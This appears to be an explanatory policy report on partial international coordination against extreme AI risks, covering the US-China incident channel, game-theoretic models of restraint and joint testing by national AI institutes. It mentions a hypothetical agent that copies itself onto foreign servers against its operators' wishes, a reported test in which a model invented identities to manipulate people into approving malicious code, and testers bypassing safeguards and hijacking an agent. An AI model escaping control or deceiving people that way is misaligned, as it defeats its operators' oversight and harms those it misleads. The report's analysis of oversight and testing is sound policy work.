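# Partial international coordination on extreme AI risks: government channels, incident reporting, and rules for finance and healthcare

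## What has to be coordinated, and how to judge a partial arrangement

Extreme AI risk is the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or enables mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. As of December 2026, no treaty or agency governs that risk worldwide. Governments and companies have made separate arrangements for parts of it. The United States and China have agreed to set up a line to warn each other of AI incidents, public testing institutes in several countries work together, and some laws require AI developers to report incidents. Older rules for banks and medical devices also cover some uses of AI.

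### Three risks that cross borders

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks on computers by itself. If one copied itself onto rented servers in several countries and kept working against its operators' wishes, the operators could no longer switch it off, and their government would have no authority over the machines abroad. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call loss of control a public cost because it threatens the developer's rivals as well as the developer. They are writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economic work, but a much weaker agent on foreign servers would already raise the question of who may shut it down.

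A large cyberattack can spread across borders because hospitals, ports and power companies in many countries run the same software. An attacker who uses a model to find one weakness may be able to exploit it in all of them. The case for international coordination rests on the few attacks that spread this way. Between July 2023 and June 2024, the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 incidents, of which 322 (about 3%) hit more than one member state, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. These figures cover attacks of every kind, with or without AI.

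A model might also help someone make a biological weapon by filling gaps in their laboratory skills. The developer, the user and the supplier of materials may each be in a different country, and a contagious disease can spread across borders. Strict rules in the developer's country offer little protection if the user can get a comparable model from another country.

### Five jobs for coordination

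Governments and companies can work together on extreme AI risks in five ways. They can warn one another of an event in progress. They can share evidence about what models can do and which safeguards work. They can also set common rules, verify that others follow them, and respond jointly after a failure.

The World Internet Conference describes how other fields divide this work among several treaties and bodies. In nuclear safety, one convention obliges states to give immediate notice of an accident that might affect other countries, and another covers requests for help. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check compliance. In climate policy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the evidence, while treaties set emission targets.

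The jobs vary widely in difficulty. A warning can take only a phone call, but a limit on AI training that outsiders can verify requires some access to a rival's data centres.

Most effort on AI so far has gone into prevention, and Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this leaves joint response badly neglected. The paper is about the safety policies that leading AI companies publish for their frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Under such a policy, a company tests its own models and commits to hold one back if it reaches a danger threshold without the required safeguards. Anthropic calls its thresholds AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical categories, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits these policies with clear triggers and named decision makers,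 but they contain no plan for the hours after prevention has failed, when rival labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments must all act without knowing what the others intend. Current policies have no explicit trigger for one of Mengesha's cases, in which a model copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further.

Mengesha's explanation is economic. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also leave companies room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know the threshold for catastrophe stopped investing enough to prevent it, even when they preferred cooperation and understood the stakes.

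Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry as the remedy. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and each lab, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and agency would file in advance what would trigger it to act and what it would then do. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the filings. Filers might post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. Mengesha concedes that organisations may file detailed plans that they lack the capacity or the intent to carry out. Mengesha also claims, more modestly and more plausibly, that a few willing parties will respond better if they know one another's plans, even if others stay out.

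### Regime complexes and comprehensive regimes

Political scientists call the agreed rules and institutions on one subject a regime. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) defines a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" and treats the lack of hierarchy as its most important feature. Within a country, a court or legislature can decide which of two conflicting rules prevails, but no one has an agreed power to do that between international institutions. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) finds that today's many young and overlapping AI bodies fit this definition.

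A comprehensive regime is a single arrangement that includes all the major AI powers, covers the main extreme risks, and has rules, verification and consequences for breach. No such regime exists for AI. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place comprehensive regimes at one end of a scale and complete fragmentation at the other, with regime complexes in between. They expect a comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful actors have similar enough interests across the whole subject. Where interests diverge, major states may prefer a loose complex to any single institution they could realistically get. Keohane and Victor did not think a loose complex would be a disaster for the climate, since loose arrangements adapt more easily under uncertainty, but they warned that looseness alone does not make a complex effective.

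This is less reassuring for AI policy than for climate policy. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a partial agreement prevents does some good, whoever stays outside, but an agreement that stops nine of ten frontier developers from releasing a dangerous model may achieve very little if the tenth releases one. Partial arrangements may also not grow. Mengesha holds that durable regimes typically start small and expand, and cites Keohane and Victor in support, but Keohane and Victor expected the climate complex to persist and thought efforts to build a comprehensive regime were unlikely to succeed.

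### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Who is in it? A rule does not reach a developer whose country stays outside. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international AI instruments and found that four admit members by shared values, among them the network of AI testing institutes. United Nations bodies are open to every state.
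2. What triggers it? The trigger may be a death, a sum of damage, a test result or a date. If the wording is vague, each party can decide that nothing reportable has happened. The alert thresholds for the US-China channel were still unclear in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
3. What is binding? A duty is binding if someone can enforce it by law. A single arrangement can mix the two kinds of promise, for instance by obliging a company to publish a safety policy while leaving the content to the company.
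4. Who checks? Verification means checking by someone other than the party that made the promise. A company's report on itself is evidence, but it is not verification.
5. What follows a breach? Possible answers include a fine, the loss of a market, retaliation by the other side and bad publicity. Sometimes nothing follows.

An arrangement can be well organised and still do badly on these questions. Guey and colleagues gave each instrument one point for each of five features: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development scored four out of five, but they are not legally binding on states.

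### When talking is enough

Inspectors and penalties are expensive, so it helps to know when an arrangement can work without them. In a simple model, two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain a dangerous line of AI development or race ahead with it. The numbers below are A's payoffs, with 4 as the best, and B's payoffs mirror them.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if cheating pays | A's payoff if joint restraint is best |
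|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 1 | 1 |

Both orderings are standard, and *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) applies them to relations between states. The game in which each side gains by cheating is the prisoner's dilemma, and the one in which joint restraint is best is the stag hunt, which writers on AI often call a trust dilemma.

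In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 rather than 3 if B restrains, and 2 rather than 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by restraining. A promise from B to restrain does not help, because even if A believes it, A still gets one point more by racing.

In the stag hunt, A prefers to restrain if B does, and races only because it fears that B will. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should restrain if p exceeds one half. Talking with B can give A that confidence. A needs less confidence when joint restraint is more valuable. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, p would only have to exceed one eighth. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that even far-from-perfect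 verification could make cooperation possible.

Verification backed by a penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose inspectors catch half of all secret racing, and a state they catch loses 3 points. Racing against a partner who restrains is then worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from joint restraint. If either the inspectors or the penalty were missing, the payoff would stay at 4. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) drew a similar distinction for international regimes in general. When states only need to avoid an outcome that both dislike, a convention is self-enforcing, but when each is tempted to cheat, the regime needs monitoring and a way to secure compliance.

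Talk helps most when both sides want the same result and one of them lacks a fact. If A's runaway agent is operating from servers in B, both governments want it shut down, and B may need only the address. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that it generally produces good outcomes and the view that no one should ever believe it. *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992) supports this with laboratory evidence that letting one player send a message made the jointly best outcome more frequent in games with a cooperative option.

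Real warnings are seldom that simple, because a government that reports an accident also reveals what its developers have built and how poorly they guarded it. It has good reason to report a catastrophe in progress, and much less reason to report a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Governments might therefore use the same channel to report catastrophes but not near misses.

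Limits on frontier development are harder still, and researchers disagree about which game describes them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states value capability relative to a rival above absolute safety, so a state that pauses alone loses security and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives more weight to the catastrophes a race could cause and arrives at a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues can produce either result by changing the inputs. If losing control is bad enough relative to the value of winning, their two states face a problem of trust. If the states are nearly level and fear of the other's first-mover advantage outweighs fear of catastrophe, both race. The dispute is therefore largely about how governments see the danger, which a game-theoretic model cannot settle.

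Two models from the autumn of 2026 add time and secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms, though they think their results might carry over to the United States and China. In their main analysis, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last when it is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide new capabilities for a while.

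Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause between two countries can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Because computing power keeps growing, a cheating country could reach the frozen frontier faster the longer the pause lasts, so monitoring has to become more intensive. In Gan's example, where the follower is six months behind, cooperation remains possible through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. These figures rest on assumed payoffs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact months.

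### The arrangements in December 2026

- US-China incident channel: the two governments agreed in September to set one up, as ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.
- Testing institutes: an international network, launched in 2024, runs joint tests of frontier models.
- Company safety policies: leading developers publish their own danger thresholds and safeguards.
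- Sharing among companies: developers voluntarily exchange information about incidents and threats.
- Reporting laws: California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act oblige developers to report certain incidents.
- Sectoral rules: finance and healthcare regulators bind the firms in their industry, whatever technology those firms use.
- Summit commitments: governments and companies have made voluntary pledges at AI summits since 2023.
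- G7 Hiroshima Process: seven large democracies back a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.
- United Nations: a scientific panel assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue gives all states a forum.
- Council of Europe convention: a treaty on AI that protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

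## The US-China dialogue and AI incident channel

The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in September 2026. Their official talks on AI had begun in 2024 and then lapsed for more than two years.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and the two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The US sent technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department. A foreign ministry diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from other ministries. The US side came to discuss the risks of advanced systems and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side protested against US restrictions on its AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum. The meeting ended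 without a joint statement, and no second round followed.

The two governments' accounts of the day suggest that the dialogue stalled because Washington wanted to discuss risk, while Beijing wanted to discuss technology restrictions that the American delegation had no mandate to lift. The election of a new US president that November also contributed.

Before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed on one point, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They affirmed this in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments published it. The promise covers only the final decision, but software that detects a missile launch or ranks targets could shape that decision long before a human formally makes it. Outsiders cannot check whether the promise is kept, because the evidence is in each state's most secret command systems. Each side probably wanted to keep this decision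 in human hands whatever the other did, so the promise is easy to keep and probably changed little.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. In a commentary ten days later, Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for bilateral talks. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists run from Stanford University, was less optimistic, seeing an "uncertain promise" in the new consultation channels the leaders had announced.

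Reuters reported on 21 July that an official AI dialogue was planned. According to Asia Times (2026), the agenda for the autumn summit would include the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, a long-standing American complaint. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, and Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear of losing. They expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever the talks produced.

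The first session took place in New York on 20 September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters (The Straits Times, *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents at the meeting and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

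Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism. Using it had advantages, because Bessent and He already met regularly and both had direct access to their leaders. But neither runs a testing institute, a cyber defence agency or a military command, and the same people were negotiating tariffs.

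### Two texts of one agreement

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening the White House issued its fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing's list followed the next day, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items, after narcotics and before two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, prints the two AI clauses together. They have the same three-sentence structure, and they differ in these places:

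| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | the two countries "established" it | they "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing's text has no such clause and uses "AI". In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the leaders' November meeting, Xi speaks of 人工智能, the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, and Trump of 超级智能, super intelligence. Chinese officials evidently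 treat "super intelligence" as Trump's own term.

This wording matters because the channel is meant for emergencies. Someone who read "SI incident" in the usual sense of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could conclude that the channel excludes every model now in use. They could also mistake an alert about an ordinary agent for news that the United States had built a superintelligence.

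The commitments that appear in both texts are limited. Agreeing to "exchange views" commits the parties only to talking. The promise to establish a channel has no deadline, and neither clause defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. Neither government presented its text as a treaty, so neither text is binding.

According to Beijing's list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item does not mention AI, but it could matter in an AI emergency. A runaway AI agent inside a power grid may look like a military attack, so officers on the military line may hear of it before the staff of the AI channel do.

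### What the American side added in November

Bessent gave details of the American plan on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Through the dialogue, the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight.

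The United States added testing before release. It does not appear in China's list from September or in the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in November. Beijing could accept a version of it fairly easily, because comparing test methods does not require either side to let the other examine its models. Without that access, though, the comparison would not amount to verification.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a more modest account on the same day. He told reporters after a G7 meeting that there had been conversations "at a technical level", but "we don't have anything to announce on it". IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) also reports that he called the matter a work in progress. His account is compatible with Bessent's if Bessent was describing what Washington wanted and Rubio was describing what it had obtained.

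Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
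- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. If a commander orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the attack breaks the first rule because the software is making military decisions alone, but it satisfies the third because a human launched the operation. Whether it breaks the second depends on what counts as a major action. Most of the hard questions about autonomous weapons involve cases that the first rule forbids and the third allows.

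The Chinese account is different again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. Neither this article nor the longer version by Yang and Wang mentions military decisions. Bessent may have been paraphrasing Xi's general remark, or the leaders may have said more than Beijing chose to publish. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

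The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a much narrower commitment on military AI than the Shenzhen understanding, but it is firmer. Both governments published it in nearly the same words, while the public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding comes from one official's television interview.

### Did the November exchange take place?

As of 5 December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the exchange due in November took place, and no results are public. Each side has some room to interpret the deadline, because the American wording is "by" November and the Chinese wording is "in" November. Under the American wording, the technical conversations that Rubio mentioned on 10 November could count as the exchange. The Chinese wording requires a meeting during the month, and the only one on record is the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen.

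It was unclear from the start who was responsible for the dialogue. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

Chinese expectations for November had been fairly specific. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiating team. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says that time had been too short in September and that both countries planned to take up the details in November. It lists three tasks. The two sides should first agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share,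 and what happens if a side fails to report. The third task is to bring more countries into the discussion.

The second task goes further than anything Bessent has described in public. A consequence for failing to report would mean that reporting was no longer purely voluntary. However, Yuyuan Tantian is not the Chinese government, and neither side has included the idea in an official text. The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and they expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

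### What a working channel needs

A channel that works under pressure needs a threshold, named staff, a message format, authentication and a duty to answer.

The threshold determines which events warrant a message. If it is too low, minor alerts will crowd the channel. The cross-border cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency counted in a single year would alone have produced almost one alert a day. If it is too high, the first message will arrive after the damage is done. Bessent has said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about "serious incidents" involving its own models, EconoTimes reported. That wording does not clearly cover a government that spots the other country's model attacking a third country.

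Someone must be on duty at night to read messages, because Beijing is thirteen hours ahead of Washington in winter and office hours hardly overlap. The duty officer needs enough technical knowledge to judge an alert and enough authority to wake a minister. EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements did not identify who would do this. The trade officials who negotiated the channel are poorly placed to run it at night, and giving it to a cyber agency or military staff would make it harder for the other side to trust.

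A fixed message format saves time and prevents some misunderstandings, but the two sides have not published one. Each message might state which system is involved, where it is running, what it is doing, how sure the sender is, and whether the sender wants help or is only sharing information. The two sides would also need a shared glossary in both languages, and they have not yet agreed on a name for the technology.

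Authentication lets the receiver confirm that a message comes from the other government. This is harder in an AI incident because an escaped system may be able to write a convincing official message. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in a British security test that became public in August, a model from the American company Anthropic invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Officials could exchange encryption keys in person and confirm each alert by a second route, though this would only verify who sent the alert, not whether its content is true.

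A duty to answer may be the hardest to secure. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined even though a line existed. A minimal duty would require each side to confirm receipt of a message within, say, thirty minutes, but not to comment on its substance. Nothing public suggests that the two governments have agreed to one.

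Only the threshold, of the five, has been described publicly, and only with one adjective. The governments may have settled more in private. Keys and telephone numbers should stay secret anyway. Secrecy about the threshold does more harm, because company employees will usually be the first to notice an incident, and they can hardly report the right events if nobody has told them which ones qualify.

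### One alert, read two ways

A hypothetical case shows how an honest warning can go wrong. At 3 p.m. on a Saturday (4 a.m. Sunday in Beijing), an American developer tells the US government that one of its AI agents has copied itself onto rented servers abroad, some of them in Guangdong. Washington sends Beijing this message: "SI incident. Agent from a US developer operating outside its control on servers in Guangdong. Contained in the United States. Request immediate shutdown of the listed addresses."

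The first difficulty is that the duty officer in Beijing may read the opening word literally, as "super intelligence", and tell superiors that the Americans have lost control of one.

"Contained" is also ambiguous. The sender means that the company has switched off every copy it could find in the United States. The recipient may take it as a guarantee that no American copies remain, or as a sign that the US government protected itself first and waited before warning anyone else.

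The list of addresses is the most useful part of the message, but it also shows how much the Americans can see of servers on Chinese soil. If a Guangdong power company reported an intrusion from one of those addresses the day before, Beijing has to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an espionage operation with a cover story.

Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing initially sees a 20% chance that such an intrusion is an accident and an 80% chance that it is espionage. Washington would always send a warning after an accident, and would falsely report an accident after 30% of failed espionage operations. If a warning arrives, the chance that it is honest is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45%. That is more than double Beijing's initial estimate, but espionage is still the more likely explanation.

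Suppose every alert must include technical details that let Chinese engineers confirm that the agent is acting without instructions, and that these are so hard to fake that Washington would try only 3% of the time. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03), or about 89%, that an alert is true. Requiring checkable details can therefore build more trust than reassurances can, because it makes false alerts harder to send.

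The request for a shutdown could also lead to a dispute over the model's files. If the agent copied itself, those files are now on Chinese servers, and they may be among the developer's most valuable property. Washington wants them deleted. Beijing has a legitimate reason to keep them, because the servers hold the evidence of what happened, and a less legitimate one, because its own laboratories would like to study them. If Chinese technicians disconnected the servers from the network but left them running, Washington might see that as theft.

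Suppose Beijing does not reply for six hours because officials there are arguing over all this, and American officials begin to consider disabling the servers. If they disable them, Beijing will see an American cyberattack on its territory a few hours after an odd message about an accident, which would seem to prove the espionage theory. A prompt receipt and a rule on who keeps the evidence would remove much of this danger, but the two governments would have to agree on both beforehand.

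### Doubts and replies

Sceptics most often complain that the two sides do not trust each other, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Rubio said that the Chinese system would always act in its own best interest. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in September Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese-backed media called similar warnings from an American executive fearmongering to help the United States.

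Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, draw the opposite conclusion from the mistrust. In the full title of *Before the first AI crisis*, they urge that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The hypothetical alert supports their view, since most of what went wrong in it was routine: an undefined word, an unanswered message and a missing rule about evidence. Officials can work on such problems when there is no crisis, even if they don't like each other. Yuyuan Tantian adds that without reports there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

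The channel would have to do much more for that second argument to hold, because a useful record of cases would have to include the near misses that governments would rather hide.

Some in Washington also doubt that China takes extreme risks seriously. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace responded to an earlier version of this doubt in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), arguing that concern about catastrophic risks had spread among China's leading scientists and policy advisers. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen are consistent with that, but his general call for human control is weak evidence of what officials would disclose in an emergency.

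A second complaint is about who attends. In Geneva, a diplomat led the Chinese delegation, which made technical discussion with the American specialists difficult. The Treasury-led talks of 2026 involve officials of high enough rank but may have worsened the lack of expertise. The technical-level conversations that Rubio mentioned would partly fix this if they bring engineers together below the ministers. In the Brookings Institution's *A Roadmap for a US-China AI Dialogue* (2024), Graham Webster and Ryan Hass advised the two governments to keep to a short list of feasible subjects, including military uses. A short agenda also helps with staffing, because each side can send people who know those subjects. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered an October 2026 Brookings panel on how to run the new dialogue.

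The third worry is that Beijing might offer cooperation on safety only in return for looser export controls, a trade known as "chips for safety". The Chinese protests in Geneva made this plausible. So far the two subjects have stayed separate. Washington kept chips out of its September proposal, and Xi still met Trump three days after the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, and called for coordination on AI safety. But this is only one test, and it came before the channel had required either side to give anything up. The trade officials who run the talks could link the subjects again whenever it suited them.

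China's Fudan University called the prospects for cooperation promising "over the long term".

At the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter pointed out that China had long favoured a broad, multilateral approach to AI, with ethical rules as well as safety, and that the new channel looked more like the narrow American one. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position and whether two countries could supply a framework for the world. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). In Xinhua's fuller account, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Guo also said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue.

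Guo did not have to choose, since a government can do both. But Guo's answer did not address a practical issue raised by the reporter's second question. If the runaway agent's servers had been in Frankfurt, neither of the two published clauses would have required anyone to call the German government.

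## Agreements between national AI testing institutes

Testing institutes are public bodies that measure what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. Unlike the US-China channel, which exists for emergencies between two rivals, they connect a larger group of friendly governments and mostly study models before anything has gone wrong. Their staff might ask a model to break into a mock company network or plan a dangerous experiment, then look for ways around its refusals. They report the results to the developer and their own government.

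Britain set up the first national AI testing institute in November 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute, it says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its first two years of tests covered cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

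### Access by agreement

Neither institute can require companies to give it access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give the British institute early access under voluntary agreements, Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that changing that would take legislation.

The American agreements began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This matters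 because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and someone may eventually get past the refusal.

President Trump created a second American route for government access to AI models in June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

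Testing institutes have found real faults through voluntary access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let both institutes probe their safeguards in 2025. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But this was an easy case, since the repair was quick and OpenAI's own customers were at risk. It is weak evidence of how a company would respond if a fix meant delaying a major release by three months.

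### From a memorandum to a network

The British and American governments signed a memorandum on AI testing on 1 April 2024. They agreed to develop common methods, exchange staff and information, and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. The memorandum is not a treaty and has no penalty for a government that stops cooperating.

Late that year the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They ran separate tests and published the results together. Both teams routinely bypassed the Claude model's built-in safeguards. The American team found that o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best earlier model the team had tested, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The lasting result was the arrangement for two governments to test the same unreleased model and compare their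 findings.

In November 2024, ten members launched a wider group in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name, which drops the word "safety", describes the work more accurately, because members compare testing methods and have not set a common level of acceptable risk.

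All ten were still members when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out at the same time. It covers how to choose tests, which settings make results comparable, how to keep records, and elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance before concluding that it cannot do something. The guide is advisory, and its intended readers include governments and private evaluators.

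Members also published separate papers on questions the network had left open in February. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish their purpose and methods but withhold test questions about weapons or hacking, because these could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data. France advised institutes short of time to settle first which decision a test will inform, and to begin with a light version. The network plans further guidance, especially on agents.

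### What three joint tests showed about comparing results

The network ran three joint exercises in its first nine months.

| Date | Models | Tasks | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | general knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, multilingual ability | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore |
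| July 2025 | a mix of open and closed models | agent tasks involving data leaks, fraud and hacking | Singapore, United Kingdom |

The first was a pilot on a model that anyone could download, so nobody had to trust a partner with a secret.

In the second exercise, teams working in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A second AI model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language checked them. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm, so where the grader and humans disagree, an apparent weakness in a model may partly reflect grading errors. The teams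 concluded that they needed translations adapted to local culture, grading instructions tested in advance and clearer rules for the human graders.

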